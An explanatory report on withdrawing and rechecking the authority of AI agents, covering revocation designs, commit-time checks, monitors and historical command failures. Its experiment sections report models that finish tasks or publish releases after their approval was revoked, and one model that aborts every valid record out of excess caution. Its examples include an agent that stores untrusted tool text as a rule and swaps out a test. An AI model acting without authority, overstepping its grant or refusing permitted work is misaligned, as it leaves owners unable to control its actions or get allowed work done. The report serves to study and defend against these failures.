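### Four ways to withdraw a token

The issuing service can notify every token holder as soon as the user withdraws authority. It can leave agents to check periodically whether their tokens are still valid. It can issue each token as a lease, which lapses after a set time unless the service renews it. Or it can issue a token for a fixed number of actions, after which the agent has to ask for another.

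Each method limits how many actions an agent can take after its authority is withdrawn. Let *v* be the number of actions the agent takes per tick, or step of simulated time (100 in the example); *d* the network delay (5 ticks); *c* the time between checks (23 ticks); *L* the length of a lease (60 ticks); and *n* the number of actions a token allows (50).

| Method | Most actions after a withdrawal | Example |
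|---|---|---|
| Notify every holder | *v* × *d* | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| Check on use | *v* × (*d* + *c*) | 100 × (5 + 23) = 2,800 |
| Let a lease lapse | *v* × *L* | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |
| Allow a fixed number of actions | *n* | 50 |

Parakhin's simulation of this case produced 500, 2,400, 6,000 and 50 unauthorised actions, with the same results in all ten runs. The agent's speed and all the delays were fixed, so the simulation mostly repeated the multiplication. Parakhin counts the 2,400 as an exact match too, but only by using a network delay of 1 tick in the formula instead of the scenario's 5.

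A fixed allowance has no advantage over a lease for slow agents. It is tighter only if *n* is less than *v* × *L*, which in this example requires an agent to take more than 0.83 actions per tick. In another of Parakhin's scenarios, ten banking agents each acted in about half of the ticks, with a 120-tick lease or an allowance of 60, so both ceilings were 60 actions per agent. Leases let through an average of 30 unauthorised actions and allowances 32, while notifying everyone let through 15 and checking on use let through 35.

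The ceilings are worst cases, so they don't always predict which method will do best. In a third scenario, an agent suddenly sped up, and software withdrew its authority automatically. Notification let through 108 actions, while checking on use let through about 11. The notices took 10 ticks to arrive, but the next scheduled check came about 2 ticks after the withdrawal in nearly every run. With a different schedule, checking could have let through many more actions.

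The allowance *n* also applies separately to each capability, or permission, that an agent holds. If three agents in a chain hold four permissions each, and every permission has an allowance of 50, the agents could take 600 actions in total after the user withdraws authority. A shared counter at the bank would prevent this, but all the agents would then depend on it.

Fifty transfers could empty an account, whereas fifty balance checks would do little harm, and Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could choose the most damaging actions available. A smaller allowance limits the damage but requires more renewals, which take up 10 percent of actions with an allowance of 10, compared with 2 percent with an allowance of 50. An allowance also doesn't expire, so an agent with 20 actions left could wait a month to use them. A token with both an allowance and an expiry would cap the total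 number of actions at *n* or *v* × *L*, whichever is smaller.

### Reaching the end of a chain

Parakhin's formula for notification assumes that the issuing service can contact each agent directly. If the notice has to pass through every agent in turn, the delays add up. With three handoffs of 5 ticks each, the last agent receives the notice after 15 ticks, by which time it could have taken 1,500 actions.

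The service can notify the last agent directly only if it knows which agent that is. An agent can pass on a macaroon without contacting the issuer, so the issuer may have no record of who holds it. Parakhin quotes a 2025 OpenID Foundation report that calls revocation across such chains "largely unsolved".

Leases can end authority without a list of the agents that hold it. If a child's lease can't outlast its parent's, the last agent loses its authority within one lease length, however long the chain is. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a related design called heartbeat-bound credentials, in which a sub-agent's credential stays valid only while its parent keeps proving that it is running. This cuts off sub-agents whose parent has shut down, but not those whose parent is still running against the user's wishes, unless something also stops the parent's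 heartbeat.

Researchers have studied withdrawing permission much less than granting it. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found mechanisms to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them while an agent is working. Only 72 of the works dealt with authority, the fewest for any of the survey's six aspects, even though many of the searches looked specifically for work on governance. The counts are estimates, and the survey came out in June 2026, before some of the designs below.

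### When authority arrives by two routes

In a simple tree, withdrawing one agent's authority also ends the authority of every agent below it. The rule is harder to state when an agent has received the same permission from two others.

Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, addressed this problem for an IBM database whose users could share tables and let others share them further. Under their rule, a withdrawal leaves the system as if the withdrawn grant had never been made. If A lets X read a table, X lets Y read it, and A then withdraws X's permission, Y also loses access, because X could not have let Y read the table without A's grant.

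The database timestamps each grant so that it can apply this rule. In the paper's example, X receives permission to delete rows from B at time 20 and from C at time 30, and passes it to Y at time 25. At time 35, B withdraws its grant. X can still delete rows because C's grant stands, but Y can't, because without B's grant X would have had no permission to pass on at time 25.

The timestamps also stop two users from keeping a withdrawn permission by granting it to each other. Suppose A grants a permission to X, X grants it to Y, and Y grants it back to X. When A withdraws its grant, X and Y each still appear to hold the permission because of the other's grant. But X's grant to Y is older than the only grant X has left, so the database removes X's grant to Y, and then Y's grant to X.

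Sometimes a grantor wants Y to lose access even if X has another source. Griffiths and Wade let users label a grant for this purpose, so that withdrawing it removes everything X passed on under the same label. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, added the opposite option of withdrawing one user's permission without removing the grants that user made. A company replacing a faulty orchestrator might want this so that the sub-agents can keep working under the new one.

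*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes the same problem in AI agents. Suppose one orchestrator handles suppliers and another handles staff expenses. Both let the same invoice agent read the company's archive, and the invoice agent lets a checking agent read it too. If the user withdraws the supplier orchestrator's grant to the invoice agent, cutting off everything below that grant would stop both agents from reading the archive, although the expenses orchestrator still needs them to.

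VERA treats the grants as a graph *G*, in which reach(*G*) is the set of agents that can trace a chain of valid grants back to a principal. When someone withdraws a grant *e*, the agents that lose the permission are

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

In the example, neither agent loses permission, because both can still trace it through the expenses orchestrator. Suppose the user withdraws both orchestrators' grants to the invoice agent at the same time. Software that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph will find another remaining route each time, so it will stop neither agent. It has to remove both grants before calculating which agents still have permission. In nearly 40,000 tests on random graphs, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent that should have lost permission about 21 percent of the time.

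If the checking agent belongs to another company, a withdrawal that runs only in the first company's systems will not reach it. VERA therefore signs the records of grants and withdrawals, so the second company can verify for itself which agents have lost authority.

Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of test workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. In all 320 withdrawals where an agent had another route, VERA let the agent continue, while cutting off everything below the withdrawn grant always stopped it. These results follow from the definitions, so they mainly show that the software applies the rule correctly. There is some evidence that the problem is common, since 31 of 47 workflow diagrams taken from 28 open-source applications had a step with more than one parent. However, the diagrams record the order of steps, not who authorised them.

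VERA's rule assumes that either route is enough on its own. If company policy requires two people to approve a payment, losing one approval should end the permission. The rule also doesn't divide budgets between grants. An agent that could draft 30,000 euros under one grant and 20,000 under another shouldn't still have 50,000 after losing the first, so the issuing service has to adjust the running total.

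A language model would be a poor place to keep these records. *ResidualAuth* (2026) tested whether models could maintain a list of grants after a withdrawal that cancelled other grants. In the cascade test, records kept by Google's open model Gemma 4 contained errors in 55 of 64 episodes, although every final record was correctly formatted. In one test case, an agent can still edit a document after such a withdrawal, but only until someone revokes another grant, g1. The summary "may edit the document" is correct at the time, but it omits that the permission depends on g1, which the agent will need to know later.

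### Work already under way

The IBM database checked a user's authority once per transaction, a short group of commands, and stored the answer until the transaction ended. Withdrawing the authority during a transaction therefore had no effect on that transaction. This was reasonable because transactions were brief, but an agent's job can last for days and leave work with several outside services.

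Suppose the user approves the supplier payments at 17:00, and the payment agent schedules them at the bank for the next morning. At 17:05 the user notices a mistake and withdraws the approval. The orchestrator asks the payment agent to cancel and gets an acknowledgement, the issuing service revokes the token, and the agent's process ends. The payments may still go out in the morning, because the bank has already accepted them and may never check the token again.

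Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what it would take to be sure that a withdrawn grant can cause nothing more. They call this state root-scoped quiescence, where the root is the original source of authority. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A central ledger marks the current version of the grant as retired. Nobody can issue new authority under it from then on.
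2. Every service that could still act on the grant, such as the bank, puts up a fence. It refuses any later action that relies on the retired version.
3. Each service produces a receipt for every action it accepted before its fence went up, and the system matches each message between services with a final outcome.
4. A verifier checks that the evidence is complete and gives one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent (it knows that something is still live) or indeterminate (some evidence is missing).

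Silence never counts as a successful withdrawal, however long it lasts. If an outside service offers no way to check on pending work, block it or find out when it will expire, the withdrawal's status stays indeterminate.

The fence stops the payments only if the bank checks each one again in the morning. If the bank committed to them at 17:00, the procedure can only record them, and the user has to arrange a cancellation or ask for the money back.

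An agent with a second grant of authority can continue working, but Zhu and Wang require it to switch to that grant in an explicit, recorded step that checks whether the grant covers the remaining work. VERA establishes that an agent still has authority, but not that it should finish a job it began under the grant the user withdrew.

Zhu and Wang tested the idea with 17 cases in a program on one machine. They scheduled an action, then tried to stop it in different ways. Cancellation alone let it through in both runs, even though the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. Retiring the grant without a fence let it through in the single run. Retiring the grant and putting up a fence stopped it in both runs. The comparison shows that the fence was needed to stop the action, but it involved no bank or other outside service. The broader guarantee rests on a proof with demanding conditions, including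 a complete list of the services through which the withdrawn grant could still have an effect.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* mentions two other things that can outlast a withdrawal: stored results that an agent keeps after losing access to their source, and retries of an operation whose outcome is unknown. Parakhin adds that an agent that has read 50 customer records still has their contents in its context after its token stops working.

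### Suspending authority without withdrawing it

Sometimes a user has reason to suspect an agent but not yet enough to revoke its grant. For example, the invoice agent might open a file that seems to contain hidden instructions. The user might want to pause any payments based on the agent's output while somebody investigates, without cancelling every grant and reissuing them all afterwards.

*Agent-ZTA* allows for this by calculating what an agent may do at the moment of each request. Let *D* be the authority that the agent received, *C* what the current state of its branch of the workflow allows, and *K* what the security policy allows given the condition of the agents involved. The agent may exercise only

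*E* = *D* ∩ *C* ∩ *K*

where ∩ means "the part they have in common". A branch can be in normal mode, a restricted mode, or a "jail" mode that permits only a short list of operations. In one worked example, a user delegates to A, A to B and B to C, and C may read and write a file. When a monitor reports that A is in a degraded state, C can still read the file but no longer write to it. C's token hasn't changed, and if A recovers, the policy can let C write again without a new grant.

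Reports also affect agents higher up the chain. If C takes in a malicious document, the system reassesses B's work that depends on C, but B's unrelated tasks continue. If a required report is missing or too old, the system refuses the request.

The paper gives worked examples but no measurements, and the model depends on other software to detect problems. A suspension also takes time to spread, because the report about A has to reach the component that makes the decision. Until then, that component uses an old copy of A's status. Operations already under way continue.

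### Changes in the wrong order

Even a short delay causes a further problem when the user makes several changes. Suppose a company removes an outside bookkeeper's agent from a shared folder at 14:00, and at 14:01 someone puts the staff salaries in that folder. If a server checks the agent's next request against the access list from 13:59, it will let the agent read the salaries, which the agent never had permission to see.

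Google's engineers call this the "new enemy" problem in a 2019 paper on Zanzibar, the system that checks permissions for services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. Zanzibar keeps copies of its permission data around the world and reads a nearby copy when it can, even a slightly old one, because this is faster. It must therefore determine when an old copy is safe to use.

When someone saves new content, Zanzibar issues a marker called a zookie, which encodes a time. The service stores the zookie with the content and sends it back whenever somebody asks to open that content. If the zookie's time is *z*, Zanzibar must check the request against permissions from a time *s*, where

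*s* ≥ *z*

The salary file's zookie dates from 14:01, so Zanzibar can't use the 13:59 list. Zanzibar could still use that list for a file that has been in the folder since Monday, so the bookkeeper's agent might be able to open that file for a short time after 14:00. This does less harm, because the agent could have read it earlier.

The method needs timestamps that agree across data centres, which Google gets from a database with closely synchronised clocks. A small company with a single issuing service could use the version numbers of its change records instead. If the payment agent prepares a batch under version 2 of the user's rules, the batch can carry that number, and the bank can refuse to check the batch against version 1.

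The order of changes also matters when one of them grants new authority. If the user lowers the payment cap to 20,000 euros and then adds a second payment agent, a service that applies the changes in reverse order could start the new agent with the old cap of 50,000.

### The 1994 shootdown over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters and helicopters belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurds in the region and enforced a no-fly zone. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. The Air Force's accident investigation found a long series of errors, several of which involved units following different versions of the same procedures.

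A fighter can identify a friendly aircraft by sending an electronic query, which the aircraft's equipment answers with a code. The operation's orders set one code for flights outside the zone and another for flights inside it. The Black Hawks were still using the outside code, apparently because their crews didn't know they had to change it. When the fighters sent a query for the inside code, they got no friendly reply.

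The helicopters were also on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The F-15 pilots expected to be the first in the zone that morning, but Army helicopters often went in first. The crew of an Air Force radar plane was responsible for controlling all four aircraft and had been in contact with the Black Hawks. Nobody on the plane told the helicopter crews to change their code or warned the F-15 pilots that the helicopters were there.

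The code was only part of the reason for the shootdown. The fighter pilots also tried a second, encrypted form of identification, which should have worked for every aircraft in the operation, but got no lasting reply from that either. They then flew close enough to see the helicopters and misidentified them. In 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the Air Force's investigation. It noted that the investigators' report had not discussed the pilots' duty to report unknown aircraft to an officer on the radar plane, who had the authority to halt the attack.

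In *Friendly Fire* (2000), his book about the case, Army officer Scott Snook called the underlying process "practical drift". Each unit gradually adapts the written procedures to its own work. This seems harmless as long as the units rarely depend on one another, so nobody corrects it. The differences become dangerous when the units suddenly have to work closely together and each assumes the others are following the original rules.

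The Black Hawks' code resembles a token that is valid in one place but presented in another. A bank that rejects a token can return an error, so the agent can ask for a new one. The helicopter crews, however, had no sign that their code had failed the check, and the fighter pilots suspected an enemy because they got no reply. A service that refuses an agent's request should therefore tell both the agent and the service that issued the token why.

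Drift is also less of a danger for a sub-agent that starts with an empty context than for an agent that runs for months with stored approvals and notes about how things are usually done. A company could regularly ask its long-running agents which version of the rules they hold, and compare the answers before two of them have to work together.

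## Checking authority at the moment of action

The withdrawal of an approval can reach a service within milliseconds and still come too late, because the service may already have checked the approval and be about to act on it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It can occur whenever a program checks a fact, does something else and then relies on the earlier result.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates the gap with a software deployment. An agent reads that it has approval to install a new version of a program and prepares the request. The owner then revokes the approval. Just before installation, the deployment service compares the files and the destination with those in the request. They match, so it installs the program. The comparison would have caught a swapped file but not the revoked approval, because a separate service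 keeps the record of approvals. The agent sees only that the job succeeded.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is *commit-time authorization*. The service checks authority at the commit point, the last moment when it can still stop the action from taking effect, and combines the check and the change in one indivisible step. A database can do this by locking the relevant records, checking the approval, writing the change and only then releasing the lock. A revocation that arrives before the check stops the action, and one that arrives during the step waits until the change is complete. The Source defence in MasDrift would not detect the revocation because it relies on the user's original request.

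### Five kinds of evidence

The service may need up to five kinds of evidence at the commit point. In the supplier payments example, suppose the user has approved a transfer of 4,200 euros, which the bank will send the next morning.

| Evidence | What must be true when the bank sends the money | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The user's approval of this transfer still stands | The user withdrew it overnight |
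| Premises | The facts behind the approval are the same | The supplier's account number has changed |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete | A second manager hasn't signed |
| Binding | The transfer is exactly the one the user approved | The request is for 42,000 euros |
| Eligibility | The agent's part of the workflow is still active | The orchestrator has cancelled this payment run |

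A justification *J* is a set of signed claims, one for each kind of evidence that the company's policy requires. Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and the other three are optional. The service that owns a fact signs the claim about it, so the agent can't write its own evidence. The action may go ahead if

there is a *J* such that, for every required kind *s*, *J*'s claim of kind *s* holds now

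If two managers have each approved the payment, and either approval is enough, the bank can still send the money after one of them withdraws. But a programmer could easily write a looser test:

for every required kind *s*, there is some *J* whose claim of kind *s* holds now

This version lets an agent combine evidence from different approvals, which Santos-Grueiro calls pooling. The paper's example is a change to a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. After the ticket moves to version 8, someone gives approval 4 for that version and then revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

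| | Is the approval live? | Ticket version it was for | Is that version current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No | 8 | Yes |

A program that checks the two conditions separately finds a live approval in the first row and a current version in the second, so it makes the change. Both claims are genuine, but no live approval covers version 8, because approval 3 was for an earlier version of the ticket and approval 4 is no longer live.

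Each signed claim names the justification it belongs to, and the service prevents pooling by rejecting any set of claims that name different justifications. Santos-Grueiro tested this with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. The software rejected a pooled request, then accepted it once the researcher removed the check on names. Pooling appears only in cases constructed for the paper, so there is no evidence yet of how often it happens in real products.

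### Seventeen faults in agent products

To see how approvals fail in practice, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the personal assistant OpenClaw. The vendors have fixed all 17 faults.

In five of them, an approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it. For instance, if an OpenClaw user approved running a script, the approval still held after someone rewrote the script. In another case, OpenClaw queued an approved action and carried it out even though the policy had become stricter in the meantime.

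In the other 12 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. Cursor showed users a command without some of the arguments that determine what it does. When a user approved an exact plugin version, Claude Code could instead install the latest code from a branch with the same name. Checking again just before the action would help in these cases only if the check also compared the action with what the user had approved.

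Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and the selection rules left out other faults, such as forged approvals. The split between 12 and five is therefore weak evidence of how common each fault is, but it shows that timing is only part of the problem.

### How agents respond to a lost approval

A careful agent might notice that its approval no longer holds and stop on its own. Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents do this, using five models on 18 tasks that required changing records in simulated services. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

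The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with the task completed without authority. Anthropic's interface blocked some of Claude Fable 5's requests under its cybersecurity rules, so that model's row covers only the runs that got an answer.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
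| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

The experiment's design partly explains the results in the first column. In 22 of each model's 36 runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change, so it could only finish without authority or fail to finish. In the other 14, the agent's ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change, yet Sol completed eight of them without authority and Sonnet completed nine.

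Notices worked well for the three strongest models. Most of Qwen's failures with a notice happened because it sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before the notice could arrive. The status tool made a large difference only to Sol, the one model that used it consistently.

A warning can also make a model too cautious. In a simpler test, the models had to commit or abort a record that software had marked valid or invalid. Qwen committed 207 of 215 invalid records. Sol committed only four invalid records, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones. Its stated reason was often that the record needed another check, which the test gave it no way to do.

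An agent can score well on an ordinary benchmark even when it acts without authority. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard benchmark, and revoked it just before the first change to the database. Four of the five models still completed all three tasks, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

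The model sometimes has no chance to detect a change before an action runs. LangChain can pause an agent and ask a person to approve an action, but it doesn't recheck the facts after approval. When the owner changed something during the pause, LangChain carried out all 28 affected writes. With commit-time checks added, it carried out none of the corresponding writes. The agents also made their own approvals out of date. All five models put two changes to the same ticket in one message, with approvals for version 7. The first change created version 8, but LangChain still made the second.

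### Revoked releases and what followed a refusal

The test closest to the deployment example used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agents fixed two old bugs in a widely used Python library, tested the result and published it. A release service controlled two destinations, production (the version customers use) and staging (a separate copy for trials), and each needed its own approval. In some runs the service revoked the production approval after the agent had read it.

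When the service checked only the files and the destination, Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 such runs, and their code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked the approval at the commit point, it refused every revoked release and allowed all 12 releases in the runs without a revocation. None of these agents looked up the approval's status before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, so their runs provide little evidence here.

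After the refusal, the three stronger models published to staging in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the remaining one. That is a good result, but the release instructions had told them to use staging if they lost production approval, so the test doesn't show what a persistent agent would try if its instructions named no alternative.

The tests with simulated services included 42 cases in which an agent could have continued legitimately after the change, for example by reading the new version and preparing the request again. Sol did so in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. Fable's 13 failures were all runs in which Anthropic's interface had refused a request. Sonnet heeded every notice but often failed to find the permitted way to continue. A correct refusal can therefore still end work that the owner would have allowed.

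### What the guarantee leaves out

Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that a service built this way never acts without a complete and current justification. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through the service, so it doesn't cover an agent that reaches the database by another route. It also assumes that the check and the action happen as one indivisible step, and that the services signing the claims are honest. The service can't take back information that an agent has already disclosed, and the proof doesn't guarantee that authorised work will get done.

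The most demanding assumption is that the policy lists every fact that matters. If a company forgets to list the supplier's account number as a premise, the bank will send an approved payment even after the number changes, because all the listed evidence is still valid.

A policy can easily omit checks for changes to the agent itself. A user who approves an agent in March bases that decision on the model, memory and tools it has at the time. By June the provider may have replaced the model, and the agent may have saved its own notes on how to work. Its token is still the same, so a bank that checks only the token can't detect these changes.

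Zhang and Zhang (2026) ask in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* when a grant should survive such changes. In their example, a user lets a coding agent investigate a failing test. The agent saves text from an untrusted tool as a permanent rule, replaces a local test with one that uses the network, and starts a sub-agent to release the software. If the original grant stays in force, all this happens under authority the user gave to a simpler agent.

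In their model a grant fixes a ceiling *B*, the largest set of effects the agent may ever cause under it. It also fixes a *transition envelope*, a list of the kinds of change that the grant can survive. If the system proposes that the agent should now have authority *P*, the agent gets at most

*P* ∩ *B*

A monitor that the agent can't modify records each change. If a change falls outside the envelope, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. For example, a user might allow new memories but not a model from a different provider. If the provider changed, the monitor would suspend the grant even if the new model attempted the same actions as the old one.

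An agent's authority can grow up to the ceiling when it meets conditions written into the grant, such as passing a series of tests. Because an agent may be able to influence its own test results, only the user can raise the ceiling, by issuing a new grant.

The need for authority can also change while the agent stays the same. An agent that moves from editing code to publishing it keeps the same model and tools, but its next mistake could affect customers. Zhang and Zhang therefore say a monitor should watch the phase of the task, along with changes to the agent's instructions, tools and sub-agents.

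The proof establishes a limit on effects, but not that the changed agent is trustworthy or that its actions suit the user. Zhang and Zhang report no experiments, and the envelope would be hard to define in practice. An agent that learns from its work may update its memory many times a day. Suspending the grant after each update would make the agent useless, while allowing all memory updates would let in the untrusted rule from the example. Commit-time authorization could use the result, since a service can require the agent's current version as one of the premises.

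Militaries usually attach authority to a post, so a ship's new captain inherits its rules of engagement. That works because someone has trained and appointed the captain. When a provider updates a model overnight, the user has made no comparable decision about the new model.

### The hospital in Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières, or MSF), which ran the hospital, put the final toll at 42 dead, including 14 of its staff, while the US military's investigation had counted 30.

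The Taliban had captured the city a few days earlier. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* describes the operation as support for an Afghan force. The Afghans planned to clear an insurgent-held building and wanted air cover. According to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), that building was about 400 metres from the hospital, and the American team on the ground had been fighting for five days.

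The investigation found that the gunship had taken off 69 minutes early because of a report of troops under fire. The crew left without a normal briefing or the no-strike list, which identifies protected sites and included the MSF hospital. A data link might have supplied the missing information in flight, but it failed, and the aircraft could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages with its headquarters.

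The crew believed someone had fired a missile at their gunship, so they moved to a more distant orbit, where the targeting system was less accurate. The coordinates for the insurgents' building led them to an open field, so they looked nearby for a building that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital. When the gunship later moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew still went by the description.

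The American commander on the ground authorised the strike without being able to see either building. The claimed authority was self-defence on behalf of the Afghan soldiers, but the crew had seen no hostile activity at the hospital. The investigators concluded that neither those who requested the strike nor those who carried it out had properly verified the target, and that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement. Even if self-defence had justified firing on the insurgents' building, it would not have covered the hospital. This was a failure of binding, as in the 12 advisories where a product did something other than what the user had approved.

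About a minute before firing, the crew told their headquarters at Bagram airfield that they were about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates were on it. The staff had no video from the aircraft and believed that the troops on the ground needed immediate protection. MSF telephoned the military 12 minutes into the attack. Headquarters took another 17 minutes to realise what had happened, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

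General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), blamed unintentional human errors and equipment failures and said none of the personnel had known the building was a hospital, Noema reports. For this reason, the investigators concluded that the strike was not a war crime, according to JURIST's *US report* (2016). In its first response, MSF left open whether the American account answered its remaining questions. Because the military was investigating itself, the report is weaker evidence about intent than about the sequence of failures, most of which embarrassed the military.

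Software would have the clearest advantage in the check at headquarters. A program can compare coordinates with a list in far less than a second and hold back an action until the comparison is complete. At Kunduz, someone had to notice a match within about a minute while believing that soldiers were in danger. A program would still have needed the correct coordinates and a current list, and it could not have judged whether the claim of self-defence was true.

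A strict check on board the gunship would also have had a serious drawback. With no list loaded, it would have refused every strike, including one to protect the troops the crew had left early to help. In the ambush at Ganjgal, headquarters withheld artillery for hours while friendly troops were under attack.

### The price of a late check

For most software, the added delay is small. CommitGate, the program Santos-Grueiro built to select a valid justification, took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on the first check than a simpler program that applied the same policy. The complete process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, most of which the simpler program also needed. A refusal can cause a much longer delay if the agent has to wait for a person to reapprove the action.

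The check becomes harder when one service keeps the approvals and another makes the change, because neither can lock the other's records. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a *reservation*, which permits one exact action, once, within a short time. The service making the change uses up the reservation in the same step as the change. But a reservation stays valid if the user revokes the approval a moment after the approval service issues it. If it lasts for a time *τ*, and each service's clock is within *ε* of the correct time, the action can happen up to

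*τ* + 2*ε*

after the reservation was issued. A shorter *τ* reduces this remaining gap but makes it more likely that the reservation will expire unused. In one test, 16 workers each tried to change a different record with reservations lasting 100 milliseconds. Almost none succeeded when they shared a single client program, which slowed them down. With a separate client program for each worker, about 96 percent did.

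Longer reservations don't help when agents compete for the same record. When 16 workers tried to change one record at once, exactly one succeeded each time, even with ten-second reservations. The first change produced a new version of the record, and the other 15 workers had approval only for the old one, so they would have had to start again.

If the approval service is down, the bank has no current evidence and has to refuse even a legitimate payment. Santos-Grueiro's experiments didn't include such failures.

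Choosing which facts to check also involves a compromise. In nine harmless cases, the services refused every action when approvals depended on a counter that changed whenever anything in the service changed, but allowed all nine when each approval depended only on facts about its own action. In the LangChain tests, where an approval covered the whole ticket, an edit to a field the agent had never read blocked its work.

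The company in the supplier payments example would have to make the same choice. If an approval depends on the supplier's whole record, a colleague who corrects a telephone number at 16:55 cancels it, and the user has to approve the payment again. If it depends only on the account number, the approval stays valid after the correction. But it would also stay valid after a change to the supplier's registered name, which might be the first sign of fraud.

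## Acting when the source of authority cannot be reached

A check just before an action works only if somebody can answer it. Suppose that at 15:20 the payment agent loses its connection to the service that issues its grants, with half of the week's payments drafted and the user on a flight until evening. The service last confirmed the grant at 15:00. The user may have withdrawn it since then, or the network may simply be down, and the agent can't tell which.

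An agent that cannot reach the source of its authority can stop, continue under the grant it last confirmed, or fall back to a smaller set of permissions that the user agreed to in advance. Sharma and Shah list these options along with retrying, proceeding with a warning, and escalating to a person. They propose that the surrounding system choose among them based partly on how fresh its evidence is, but they leave the detailed rules to a later document.

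### Eisenhower's advance authorisation

In the 1950s American planners feared that a surprise Soviet attack could kill the president, or cut every line to Washington, before anyone ordered a response. President Eisenhower therefore gave a few senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, an arrangement called *predelegation*. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates the first instructions, for air defence, to 1956 and the broader ones to late 1959.

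The instructions to the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, survive in part in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The commander could act only when there was clearly no time for the president or a stand-in to decide. The permission had no fixed end date and was "effective only until it is possible to communicate with the President".

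According to the National Security Archive's (2001) summary of the rule, an attack on American forces abroad counted only if it was on "major" forces and evidently meant to put them out of action. Eisenhower trusted his commanders to obey the instructions, but he worried that they could misread loose wording. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records him asking in December 1958 whether, if a submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would suddenly decide to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. His advisers replied that each commander's separate instructions would deal with such cases.

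The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them all if he lost contact. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible, although the declassified text has large gaps and may have required other evidence too. He had to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, which left some time to correct a mistake.

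According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower did not want these commanders to pass the authority on to subordinates, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. At least one commander may have done so anyway. *Pre delegation authority*, an encyclopedia entry and a weak source, reports that the Pacific command's link to Washington failed for part of every day, and that its commander, Admiral Harry Felt, delegated his authority to the next level down. If so, losing contact with the president was routine in the Pacific and was poor evidence of war.

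### What Kennedy and Johnson inherited

On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster showed Kennedy the book of advance authorisations (Burr, 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). Later that month McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a commander who faced a substantial Soviet military action and couldn't reach the president could start a nuclear war. Kennedy left the instructions in place, so they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis.

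In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that only the president should decide whether to launch, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. But in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of Eisenhower's plan, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as the original. Bundy described the updated version that September in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

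| Emergency | Duty to contact the president first | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack that has struck the US | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
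| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

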